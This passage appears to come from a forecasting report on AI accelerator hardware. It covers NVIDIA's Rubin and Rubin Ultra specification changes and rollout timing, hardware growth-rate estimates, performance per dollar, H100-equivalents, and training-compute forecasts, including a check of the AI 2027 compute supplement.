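| Majority of new spending | November 2022 to January 2023 | February to April 2025 | not by October 2026 |
| Launch to first shipments | 6 to 7 months | 7 to 10 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Launch to majority | 7 to 10 months | 10 to 13 months | more than 10 months |

The evidence for the majority dates differs slightly between generations. For Hopper, NVIDIA said that H100 revenue in that quarter was already much higher than A100 revenue. For Blackwell, it said that the generation made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue, which excludes networking.

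NVIDIA published a bandwidth figure for Rubin at GTC in March 2025, before the chip's launch and at least 16 months before the first production shipments. The specification therefore had more time to change than Blackwell's did.

Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) puts data-centre revenue in Rubin's first quarter of shipments at $107.6 billion, so Rubin's share was about 19%. Blackwell's $11 billion in its first quarter of production was 31% of a much smaller total. NVIDIA could therefore call each generation its fastest ramp ever, although Rubin was replacing its predecessor more slowly than Blackwell had.

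Blackwell's revenue then rose to roughly $24 billion in its second quarter, 2.2 times its first-quarter revenue. If Rubin grew by the same factor, it would bring in about $44 billion between November 2026 and January 2027. NVIDIA expects total revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, of which data centres would contribute about $121 billion at their current share. Rubin would then make up 36% of data-centre revenue and would probably pass half between February and April 2027, 13 to 16 months after its launch.

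In November 2026, World Journal's supply-chain report *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* said that a shortage of HBM4 had delayed Rubin's volume production from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027, and that GB300 servers still made up most shipments. NVIDIA has not confirmed a delay. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that Rubin was off to an "explosive start" and the roadmap was on track. Both accounts can be true, since NVIDIA can sell $20 billion of Rubin hardware in a quarter and still have too little memory to meet its original schedule.

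Memory is likely to remain a constraint. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites a report that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have sold all their HBM capacity through 2027. SK hynix's chief executive expects shortages to last until 2030. NVIDIA's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts.

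Customers also need time to put hardware into use after it ships. NVIDIA says its largest cloud customers put Rubin systems into production within about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Smaller customers wait longer. Thunder Compute's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026) found that no cloud provider offered Rubin on demand in November 2026, and that every live deployment was a reserved cluster under contract. A forecast of training compute should therefore add at least a month to the shipment date for the largest developers and several months for everyone else.

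### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Specifications and dates are less certain for products that exist only on a roadmap. For Rubin Ultra, the four-die chip due in 2027, NVIDIA first announced 1 TB of HBM4E (a faster successor to HBM4) and a peak of 100 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. It showed the hardware at GTC in 2026. NVIDIA planned to put the chips in a new rack called Kyber, which links 144 packages.

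Since then, three parts of that plan have come into doubt:

- In June 2026, reports circulated that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die design because it was too hard to manufacture, and would join two dies instead. NVIDIA had not commented when Tom's Hardware returned to the subject later in the year.
- In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because of the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the modules inside the rack. Asianet Newsable adds that NVIDIA had also cancelled an alternative that placed two 72-GPU racks back to back. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its "roadmap is intact" but did not say whether Kyber was late.
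- The Information, a technology news site, later reported that NVIDIA was testing Rubin Ultra with 192 GB or 256 GB of memory, and with HBM4 in place of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware asked NVIDIA about this and had no answer when it published.

NVIDIA has therefore not denied any specific claim. A company can keep a product on its roadmap while changing its date, memory and number of dies, so a general assurance is weak evidence about any of them. The reports are not independent confirmation either, because they come from a few outlets that rely on unnamed sources. Companies also routinely test configurations they never sell.

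If the reports are right, Rubin Ultra would have 192 GB of memory, a third less than Rubin. Two dies of the kind NVIDIA announced would reach about 50 PFLOP/s, the same as Rubin, so Rubin Ultra would need better dies or faster links to improve on Rubin.

### Putting a range on each figure

A forecaster can limit the damage from such changes in four steps.

1. Save a dated copy of every specification page, including the footnotes. Vendors overwrite their pages, and other companies' copies can be out of date. Thunder Compute was still listing 22 TB/s in November, as was GIGABYTE, a server maker, in the equivalent figure for the whole rack. A vendor's own pages can also disagree with one another. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* gave 160 TB/s for an eight-GPU Rubin server, while the page for the eight-GPU board gave 176.

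2. Read the footnotes to see which figures the vendor still treats as provisional. The September cuts were largest for the eight-GPU board, whose values NVIDIA had labelled preliminary. The arrival of samples does not end this stage. When NVIDIA sent out the first Rubin samples in February 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* inferred that the company had almost certainly frozen the chip's performance specifications. The bandwidth cut came about six months later.

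3. Compare each figure with what suppliers have agreed to make. For memory, this means working out the speed per pin and setting it against the JEDEC standard. The calculation would have flagged Rubin's bandwidth as a risk from September 2025 and the MI455X's as fairly safe.

4. Give each specification its own range. Peak compute has moved least. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* already listed Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s and 288 GB in its account of the first announcement, and both figures still hold for the rack version. The dense NVFP4 rate went from 33.3 PFLOP/s in September 2025 to 35 in January 2026. A range of about 7% either way covers every change to Rubin's compute. For memory that must run faster than the standard, the range should extend from the standard speed to the advertised one, or 16.4 to 22 TB/s for Rubin. The middle of that range is 19.2 TB/s, exactly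 NVIDIA's revised figure, but this is one case and the match is partly luck.

Forecast ranges for chips still on a roadmap should extend above the announced figures as well as below them. Rubin's delivered bandwidth is almost 1.5 times the figure NVIDIA announced in March 2025, even after the cut. A forecaster who had discounted that early figure, assuming that vendors always exaggerate, would have been less accurate than one who had accepted it.

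Dates need a range too, and the three generations suggest 6 to 10 months from launch to first production shipments and 7 to 16 months from launch until a generation accounts for most new spending. The later end of each range is more likely while HBM is scarce. For Rubin Ultra, two scenarios are more useful than a single range because the disagreement is about which product NVIDIA will build. In one, the announced 100 PFLOP/s package arrives in 2027, and in the other, a package of about 50 PFLOP/s arrives in 2027 and the Kyber rack follows in 2028.

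## Measuring the rate of hardware improvement

A forecaster who has a dense compute rate and a date for several chips can fit a growth rate to them and extend it to chips that no vendor has announced. The usual model is exponential growth:

performance = a × e^(b × t)

Here t is time in years, and a and b are constants. Taking natural logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b, which linear regression can estimate. The annual growth rate is e^b − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b, or 0.693 ÷ b. With only two chips, b is the natural logarithm of their performance ratio, divided by the years between their launches. A chip four times as fast as one launched three years earlier gives b = 1.386 ÷ 3 = 0.462, which means growth of 59% a year and a doubling time of 1.5 years.

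### Two estimates of 16-bit growth

Two research groups fitted this model to datasheet peaks and got very different answers.

| | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | about 170 accelerators from many companies |
| 16-bit compute | 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years | 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years |
| Memory capacity | doubling every 3.3 years | doubling every 4 years |
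| Memory bandwidth | doubling every 3.4 years | doubling every 4.1 years |

Epoch AI's memory figures come from its earlier study of 47 chips, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Over five years, 16-bit compute increases 11-fold if it grows 62% a year, but less than fivefold at 36%.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable model or if a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning. The list therefore includes gaming cards, workstation cards and small inference chips, and each has the same weight in the fit as an H100. Slow chips released in later years flatten the fitted line. For example, NVIDIA's L20 came out in 2023 with 59 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on its ordinary cores, less than the A100 had in 2020.

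The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch AI puts ordinary cores and tensor cores in separate series, and its 36% figure comes from the ordinary one. In its data, FP16 performance on ordinary cores rises from 31 trillion FLOP/s for the V100 of 2017 to about 130 trillion for the H100 of 2022, or 31% a year. On tensor cores, the same two chips go from about 125 trillion to 990 trillion, or 48% a year. The separation is incomplete, because the ordinary series lists the B200 and B300 at their tensor-core rates.

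Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever cores are faster on each chip. They argue that the two kinds compete for space on the die, so a designer can trade one for the other. Their approach better describes what AI developers gained, since training runs almost entirely on tensor cores. But it also includes two one-time jumps in the trend. The first is the switch to FP16, which counts as growth because GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware and the researchers used their 32-bit rates instead. The second is the arrival of tensor cores in 2017.

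The fastest NVIDIA GPU went from 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 2007 to 2,250 trillion in 2025, which is growth of 63% a year. Part of that growth came from two jumps, a factor of two from FP16 and a factor of four from the V100's tensor cores over its ordinary ones. Dividing these out as a rough correction leaves 45% a year, which is a safer rate to extend into the future than the uncorrected one.

Looking only at the best chips changes the growth estimates less. When Del Sozzo and colleagues kept only the top GPU of each year, their estimate of annual growth rose from 62% to 69% for 16-bit performance and from 23% to 30% for memory bandwidth.

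The two groups may also disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in raw machine learning performance per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015. That estimate nearly matches the MIT figure, probably because it counts each chip's fastest units.

### From the A100 to Rubin

Recent NVIDIA flagships give a shorter trend that a forecaster can check by hand. The table uses formal launch dates and dense rates per package. The A100's 8-bit entry is its integer rate.

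| Step | Years | BF16 gain | BF16 growth per year | 8-bit gain | 8-bit growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.9 | 3.2x | 86% | 3.2x | 86% |
| H100 to B200 | 2.0 | 2.5x | 59% | 2.5x | 59% |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.8 | 1.6x | 30% | 3.5x | 100% |
| A100 to Rubin | 5.6 | 12.8x | 57% | 28x | 80% |

In BF16, each step is slower than the one before, and the last is much slower. In 8-bit arithmetic, the last step is the fastest. The table could therefore be used to argue that hardware progress is slowing down or speeding up, depending on the number format.

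Four chips are also too few to estimate a growth rate precisely. A regression through the four BF16 figures gives 57% a year, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 34% to 85%, which includes both the Epoch AI and MIT estimates. The rate falls to 45% without the A100 and rises to 72% without Rubin. Adding the B300, which has no more BF16 compute than the B200, lowers the rate from the 57% estimate to 54%.

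Longer series have fewer independent points than they appear to, because they include closely related chips that narrow the confidence interval without adding much evidence. The MIT fit to the best chips has 18 points, and its line explains 98% of the variation, but nearly any smooth curve fits well when the data span a factor of more than 6,000. The nine points since 2017 come from only four generations of hardware, because variants such as the V100S and the A100X fill the years between launches. The full set of 102 GPUs also includes six models from the V100's generation alone.

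Measured training speeds give a rough check on which number format to use. Blackwell trained 3 times as fast as Hopper in MLPerf, and Rubin trained 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as GB200, depending on the test. Multiplying these gains gives a speedup of 5.7 to 8.1 times in 3.8 years, or 58% to 74% a year. Over the same period, peak BF16 compute grew 45% a year and peak FP8 compute grew 78%. The measured rate falls between the two, but neither is a clean match because the measured gains include better software and the move to 4-bit training.

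Memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than either long-run study would suggest. It rose 59% a year from the H100 to Rubin, even at the lower figure NVIDIA published in September 2026. FP8 compute grew faster than that and BF16 compute grew more slowly, so the usual finding that memory lags behind arithmetic now holds for FP8 but not for BF16.

### What a release date leaves out

Datasets give each chip one release date, which can be when it was announced or when it was first delivered. Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022, about when it began shipping, but the B200 to March 2024, when NVIDIA announced it, at least seven months before production shipments. By these dates, BF16 compute grew 86% a year between the two chips. It grew 59% a year if both chips are dated by announcement, and about 53% if both are dated by first shipment.

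A forecaster can use either launch dates or shipping dates, as long as the choice is consistent. According to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales, the A100 started shipping in June 2020 and Rubin between August and October 2026. By shipping dates, BF16 compute grew about 50% a year, a little less than by launch dates, because Rubin took longer to reach customers after its launch than the A100 did.

A release date also doesn't show when buyers switch. A100s remained NVIDIA's dominant product until late 2022, and Hopper chips were still selling in late 2025, more than a year and a half after the Blackwell launch. To estimate how much compute the world is adding, a forecaster needs sales data.

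### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI combines sales and price estimates for 24 chips into a single figure for each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so an FP8 rate counts the same as a BF16 rate half as high. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The growth rate is fitted to 12 quarters of data and has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

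Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. GB200 and GB300 racks went from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to 47% of spending two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. The GB200 itself barely improved, going from 1.72 times the H100's performance per dollar at first to 1.76 times a year later. The average rose because buyers switched to Blackwell, so it will probably flatten once nearly everyone is buying it and jump again as Rubin takes over. A forecast that assumes a constant 49% a year will therefore be too high in some years and too low in others.

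This measure also depends on number format. The GB300's dense 4-bit rate is three times its FP8 rate, so its TPP is 1.5 times the GB200's, even though the two chips are equally fast in FP8 and BF16. Epoch AI's ratings appear to use the 4-bit peak. If they used FP8, the GB300 would have about 12% less performance per dollar than the GB200, and the gain in average performance per dollar over 2025 would fall from 1.8 times to about 1.5 times.

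Prices are the weakest part of such data. NVIDIA doesn't normally publish them, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find their prices. Launch prices also don't reflect later discounts. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $34,000 on release, but estimates that buyers paid $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes these chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

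Studies based on launch prices find slower growth. According to Epoch AI's overview, performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 32% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 41% a year for 16-bit compute. The 49% figure is higher mainly because it covers a short period that includes one very large jump between generations.

### H100-equivalents

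Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's Ironwood does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million Ironwoods count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and the leading labs use them for training.

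According to Epoch AI, the choice of format usually makes little difference, because halving the bits normally doubles the speed. The newest NVIDIA chips break that rule. The table shows how many H100s one chip is worth under three conventions:

| | BF16 | FP8 | TPP, using the best format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 (8-bit integer) | 0.32 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
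| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

A Rubin GPU counts as 3.5 GB300s under the standard conversion to H100-equivalents, but in MLPerf it trained DeepSeek-V3 only 1.9 times as fast per GPU. On that evidence, replacing GB300s with the same number of H100-equivalents in Rubins would cut training output by nearly half. H100-equivalents worked well for comparing Hopper and Blackwell fleets, but growth measured in them will probably look faster than it is as Rubin's share rises.

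H100-equivalents also don't account for memory or the links between chips. Improvements in these explain why inference capacity for AI agents grew much faster than 8-bit compute in the year to mid-2026.

### New computing capacity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, the latest in the data.

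This growth comes from buyers spending more and from each dollar buying more compute. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers in the last quarter of 2025 spent 1.56 times as much as a year earlier, after inflation, and got 1.8 times the performance per dollar. Together, these increases gave them 2.8 times the compute.

Counting chips alone would miss much of the improvement in hardware. Broadcom makes TPUs for Google, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in compute, because the newer TPUs are more powerful.

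Epoch AI estimates the sales figures from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. For most quarterly estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about NVIDIA and least confident about Amazon. Where a company's financial quarters do not match the calendar, it assumes that sales were constant within each period, which blurs the start of a new chip generation. The data cover delivered chips, some of which come online later.

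### Why older growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several other rates for similar-sounding measures. It once put growth in NVIDIA's total computing power at 2.3 times a year since 2019, and later put growth in total capacity across all major chip designers at 3.3 times a year since 2022. Neither contradicts the current figure of 2.5, because they cover different companies and years. They also measure the stock of all chips sold so far, while the current figure measures the flow of new chips each quarter.

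The total stock of compute and the amount added each year grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a long time. Suppose the industry adds 1 unit of compute in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Annual additions grow sixfold, then 2.5-fold in each of the next two years. The stock goes from 1 to 7 to 22 to 59.5, so it grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount of newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners retire, but most of the stock is so new that this makes little difference.

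### Which rate to use

| Question | Rate |
|---|---|
| How much faster will NVIDIA's next flagship be in a fixed format? | about 1.5 times a year, with a range of 1.3 to 1.9 |
| How quickly do AI accelerators of all kinds improve? | 1.36 times a year |
| How much more compute does the average dollar buy? | 1.49 times a year, in jumps |
| How fast is the supply of new compute growing? | 2.5 times a year |

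The first rate suits estimates for a product still on a roadmap, but only for a few years ahead, because it doesn't account for physical limits. For a developer with a fixed budget, performance per dollar is more useful than chip speed, because flagship prices have risen too. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the release price of NVIDIA's top GPU grew 23% a year from 2007 to 2025.

The 2.5-fold growth in new compute already includes better chips, so multiplying it by 1.49 would count the same improvement twice. Dividing it by 1.49 instead gives the growth in spending on chips, about 1.7 times a year. That growth depends more on company budgets and factory capacity than on datasheet specifications.

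## Using chip trends to forecast training compute

A forecaster who knows how fast chips are improving needs three more numbers to estimate the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a convenient test. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data that SemiAnalysis examined suggest OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 0.31 PFLOP/s in BF16, so 95 days at 35% utilisation gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole cluster.

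A datasheet supplies only one of the four factors, and the utilisation has to refer to the same number format as the peak.

Few developers publish their utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI study, assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded answers, it gives 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Utilisation is lower in this stage because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. A cluster that spends half its time on pretraining at 35% and half on reinforcement learning at 10% averages 22.5%, so it does 36% less computing than a forecaster would expect from the pretraining rate alone. That loss almost cancels Rubin's whole BF16 gain over Blackwell.

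Published totals also use different units. Training a given model takes about the same number of operations in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, but some forecasters count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. The totals in this section count all operations equally, whatever their format, except where a total comes from a forecaster who specified a format.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

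Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Because the factors behind this growth multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its annual growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total's. For example, Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, so its share is ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5, or 21%. The table uses the two growth rates for chips from the previous section (1.36 for accelerators of all kinds and 1.5 for NVIDIA's flagships) and assigns the rest to the number of chips.

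| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.4x to 2.6x | 54% to 60% |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 21% |
| Better chips | 1.36x to 1.5x | 19% to 25% |

In its own breakdown, Epoch AI attributes less of the growth to the number of chips, about 40% among the ten largest models and 48% among the top five. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which leaves roughly 20 to 27% for better chips, much the same as in the table. Utilisation has contributed little, rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with estimates. Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the sample was so small.

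If chips had stopped improving in 2020 and nothing else had changed, training compute would still have grown by a factor of 3.3 to 3.7 a year. Because better chips account for only a small share of compute growth, errors in forecasting them have a limited effect. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months, so a forecaster who overestimates a new chip's performance by a factor of two will be about five months early in predicting when a run of a given size becomes possible. Using an advertised tenfold gain when the real gain is 2.7-fold makes the forecast about ten months early.

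Chips may matter more in the next few years because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. In a separate forecast of power demand, Epoch AI expects growth in run length to slow to 10 to 20% a year, since developers want short cycles while the field moves quickly. If run length grows 15% a year and chips improve 1.5 times a year, developers would need 2.9 times as many chips each year to keep training compute on its fivefold annual trend.

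### A forecast for 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation. For Blackwell in BF16, the identity gives

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Replacing Blackwell with Rubin gives anything from 1.1 × 10^27 to 9.5 × 10^27, depending on which number the forecaster takes from the announcement:

| Basis | Sustained speed this implies, per GPU | Training compute |
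|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, BF16 peak | 0.9 PFLOP/s | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, BF16 peak | 1.4 PFLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Blackwell × 2.7, the speedup measured on DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 PFLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, FP8 peak | 6.1 PFLOP/s | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| Blackwell × 10, an advertised gain | 8.8 PFLOP/s | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 peak | 12.3 PFLOP/s | 9.5 × 10^27 |

The middle column shows which of these are credible. In MLPerf, a GB300 sustained about 1.65 PFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 in June 2026, and in November Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as a GB300. That puts Rubin at about 3.2 PFLOP/s, or perhaps 4 if the GB300 had sped up since June. These were short, heavily tuned runs, whereas the last three rows would need each GPU in a 100,000-GPU cluster to run at 1.5 to 4 times that speed for three months.

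The FP8 and NVFP4 rows are wrong because they carry over a 35% utilisation that fits a BF16 peak. The tenfold figure is wrong because NVIDIA's and CoreWeave's claims are for tokens served per megawatt, while the forecast needs operations per GPU in training. NVIDIA projects that training on Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs, which would give a forecast of 2.7 × 10^27 operations.

The most defensible central estimate is 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, with 1.1 × 10^27 as a cautious estimate for a developer who still trains in BF16. The Blackwell baseline of 0.9 PFLOP/s is reasonable because it is about three quarters of what a GB200 sustains in MLPerf, which leaves some room for failures and less careful tuning. The central estimate uses a speedup of 2.7, which comes from a mixture-of-experts model. The speedup on Llama 3.1 8B was 1.9, which would lower the estimate to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

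The identity also gives the number of chips a training run needs. To perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 35% of the BF16 peak, a developer would need about 370,000 H100s or 147,000 B200s. At the measured speedup, 54,000 Rubin GPUs would be enough.

### When power, money or memory is the limit

Developers usually plan around a fixed amount of power or a fixed budget rather than a chosen number of GPUs, and the whole industry shares a fixed supply of HBM. The number of Rubin GPUs that replace a given number of Blackwells depends on which limit applies. The table keeps the assumptions of 90 days and 35%, and gives compute in units of 10^26 FLOP.

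| Held fixed | B200s | Rubin GPUs | B200 compute | Rubin compute, BF16 | Rubin compute, measured speedup | Gain, measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 18.4 | 2.7x |
| Power, 100 MW | 53,500 | 40,000 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 2.0x |
| Budget, about $400 million | 100,000 | 51,500 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 1.4x |
| HBM, 19.2 million GB | 100,000 | 66,700 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 1.8x |

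When a site's power is fixed, the relevant metric is sustained compute per watt, counting the power used for cooling and networking. The figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs comes from NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design, which allows 2.5 kW per GPU, and the Blackwell count is based on SemiAnalysis' estimate of 1.87 kW per GPU. The twofold gain is probably too high, because the MLPerf systems may have drawn more than 2.5 kW per GPU. SemiAnalysis' serving figures imply 3.4 kW. At that power, the site would hold about 29,000 Rubin GPUs, and the gain would fall to 1.5 times.

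For a fixed budget, the relevant metric is sustained compute per dollar. A budget of $400 million covers 100,000 B200s for 90 days at SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.84 an hour for owning and running a GB200 GPU. At $3.57 an hour, the same money pays for about half as many Rubin GPUs, so a developer who trained only in BF16 would get less compute from Rubin than from Blackwell. Extrapolating Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year in performance per dollar would have predicted a doubling over the 1.8 years between the two launches, and Rubin's FP8 peak per dollar did rise 1.8 times. The measured gain is smaller because Rubin's utilisation is lower. That gain may grow as software matures and prices fall, as the H100's price did.

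When HBM is scarce, the relevant metric is compute per gigabyte of memory. Rubin carries 1.5 times as much memory as the B200, so the same HBM supply is enough for only two thirds as many GPUs. The B300 has 288 GB, the same as Rubin, so Rubin's full 1.9-fold gain over it in compute per GPU is also a gain per gigabyte. These comparisons treat a gigabyte of HBM4 as equal to a gigabyte of the older HBM3E, although HBM4 is probably harder to make.

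The limit on training compute differs for the industry, a single site, and a single company. For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI found that advanced packaging (the step that joins compute dies to their memory) and HBM limited chip production in 2025, while the supply of compute dies did not. At a particular site the limit is usually power, but according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, electricity is unlikely to restrict training in general before 2028. For a single company, the limit is usually money or how much compute its cloud providers can deliver.

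### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The best-known forecast to use a chip roadmap is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI research speeds up until it produces superintelligence. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected the world's stock of AI chips, the share each company would control and the size of the training runs that would follow. Enough of the period has passed to check several of the inputs:

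| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, about 16 million in operation |
| Leading company's compute in 2025 | 1 million on average | OpenAI went from about 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit peak | 6 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s |
| Rubin's gain over the B200 | 2.4x | 1.6x in BF16, 1.9x to 2.7x measured in training |
| Site power per Rubin GPU | 3.3 kW | 2.5 kW in NVIDIA's design, 3.4 kW implied by SemiAnalysis |
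| Rubin in mass production | late 2026 | first production shipments between August and October 2026 |

The estimates of stock and of OpenAI's share come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of chips in operation is based on a one-quarter delay between sale and use. A two-quarter delay would lower it to about 12 million.

Dean overestimated Rubin's 16-bit speed by half. The forecast multiplied a 1.2-fold increase in die size, a 1.7-fold gain from the move to a 3 nm process and a 1.1-fold gain from other changes to get about 2.2. Rubin's compute dies are no larger than Blackwell's, and NVIDIA used some of the added transistors for FP8 and FP4. The forecast 2.4-fold gain was still close to what Rubin delivers in training, because developers now do most of the arithmetic in lower precision. Since Dean got roughly the right speedup from the wrong mechanism,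 this result gives little reason to trust the same method for the next chip.

A 1.5-fold error in the peak rate would matter little next to the forecast's training runs. Dean projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, and one of 2 × 10^28 by March 2027. The smaller number follows from the identity. The leading company has 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of its share for training, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Over eight months at 30% utilisation, these perform about 4 × 10^27 operations.

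The 9% share was about right, but the 40% is the weak input. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training runs of released models, and Dean assumed that 30% of a leading company's compute would go to serving customers. If the other 70% is research and development, final runs take about 7% of the total. Using 7% in place of 40% cuts the projected run from 4 × 10^27 to about 7 × 10^26. Part of the gap is a difference in definition, because Dean's 40% also includes attempts that a company never releases. But even with correct chip specifications, anyone who reads the projection as the training compute of the next released model would overestimate it by a factor of nearly six.

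Dean's growth rate for the stock may also be too low. Dean forecasts that the stock will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, to 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million. Dean correctly identified packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks but assumed they would limit production growth to a factor of 1.65 a year.

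### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. Power is likely to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. The paper leaves open whether anyone will pay for a run that large.

The same Epoch AI report estimated that delays between chips would cap a training run at a much higher level, 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP on the hardware of the time. Larger batches spread the delays over more text, but beyond a certain batch size extra tokens help little, so a larger model needs more sequential steps.

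At the sustained speed in the central forecast above, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 3.6 million Rubin GPUs running for nine months. At 3.4 kW each, they would draw about 12 GW. If chips improve by a factor of 1.5 each year until the middle of 2030, the run would need about 900,000 chips, which would still be a cluster several times larger than any today.

Training runs in 2025 fell below the earlier trend, though nothing since 2024 rules out the forecast. Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep to the pattern of earlier GPT models, and that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that GPU supply was a constraint. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 GPUs, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and serving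 customers. If each generation uses 100 times more compute than the last, capacity must grow tenfold each year when generations are two years apart, or about fivefold when they are three years apart.

### How much compute goes into the final run

OpenAI's small share for final runs could have been a peculiarity of one company in one year. Denain and Wu tested this with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market listings in January 2026 required them to disclose their spending on research compute. They estimated the cost of each released model by turning the identity into a price:

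cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and ran 50,000 simulations to carry the uncertainty through.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
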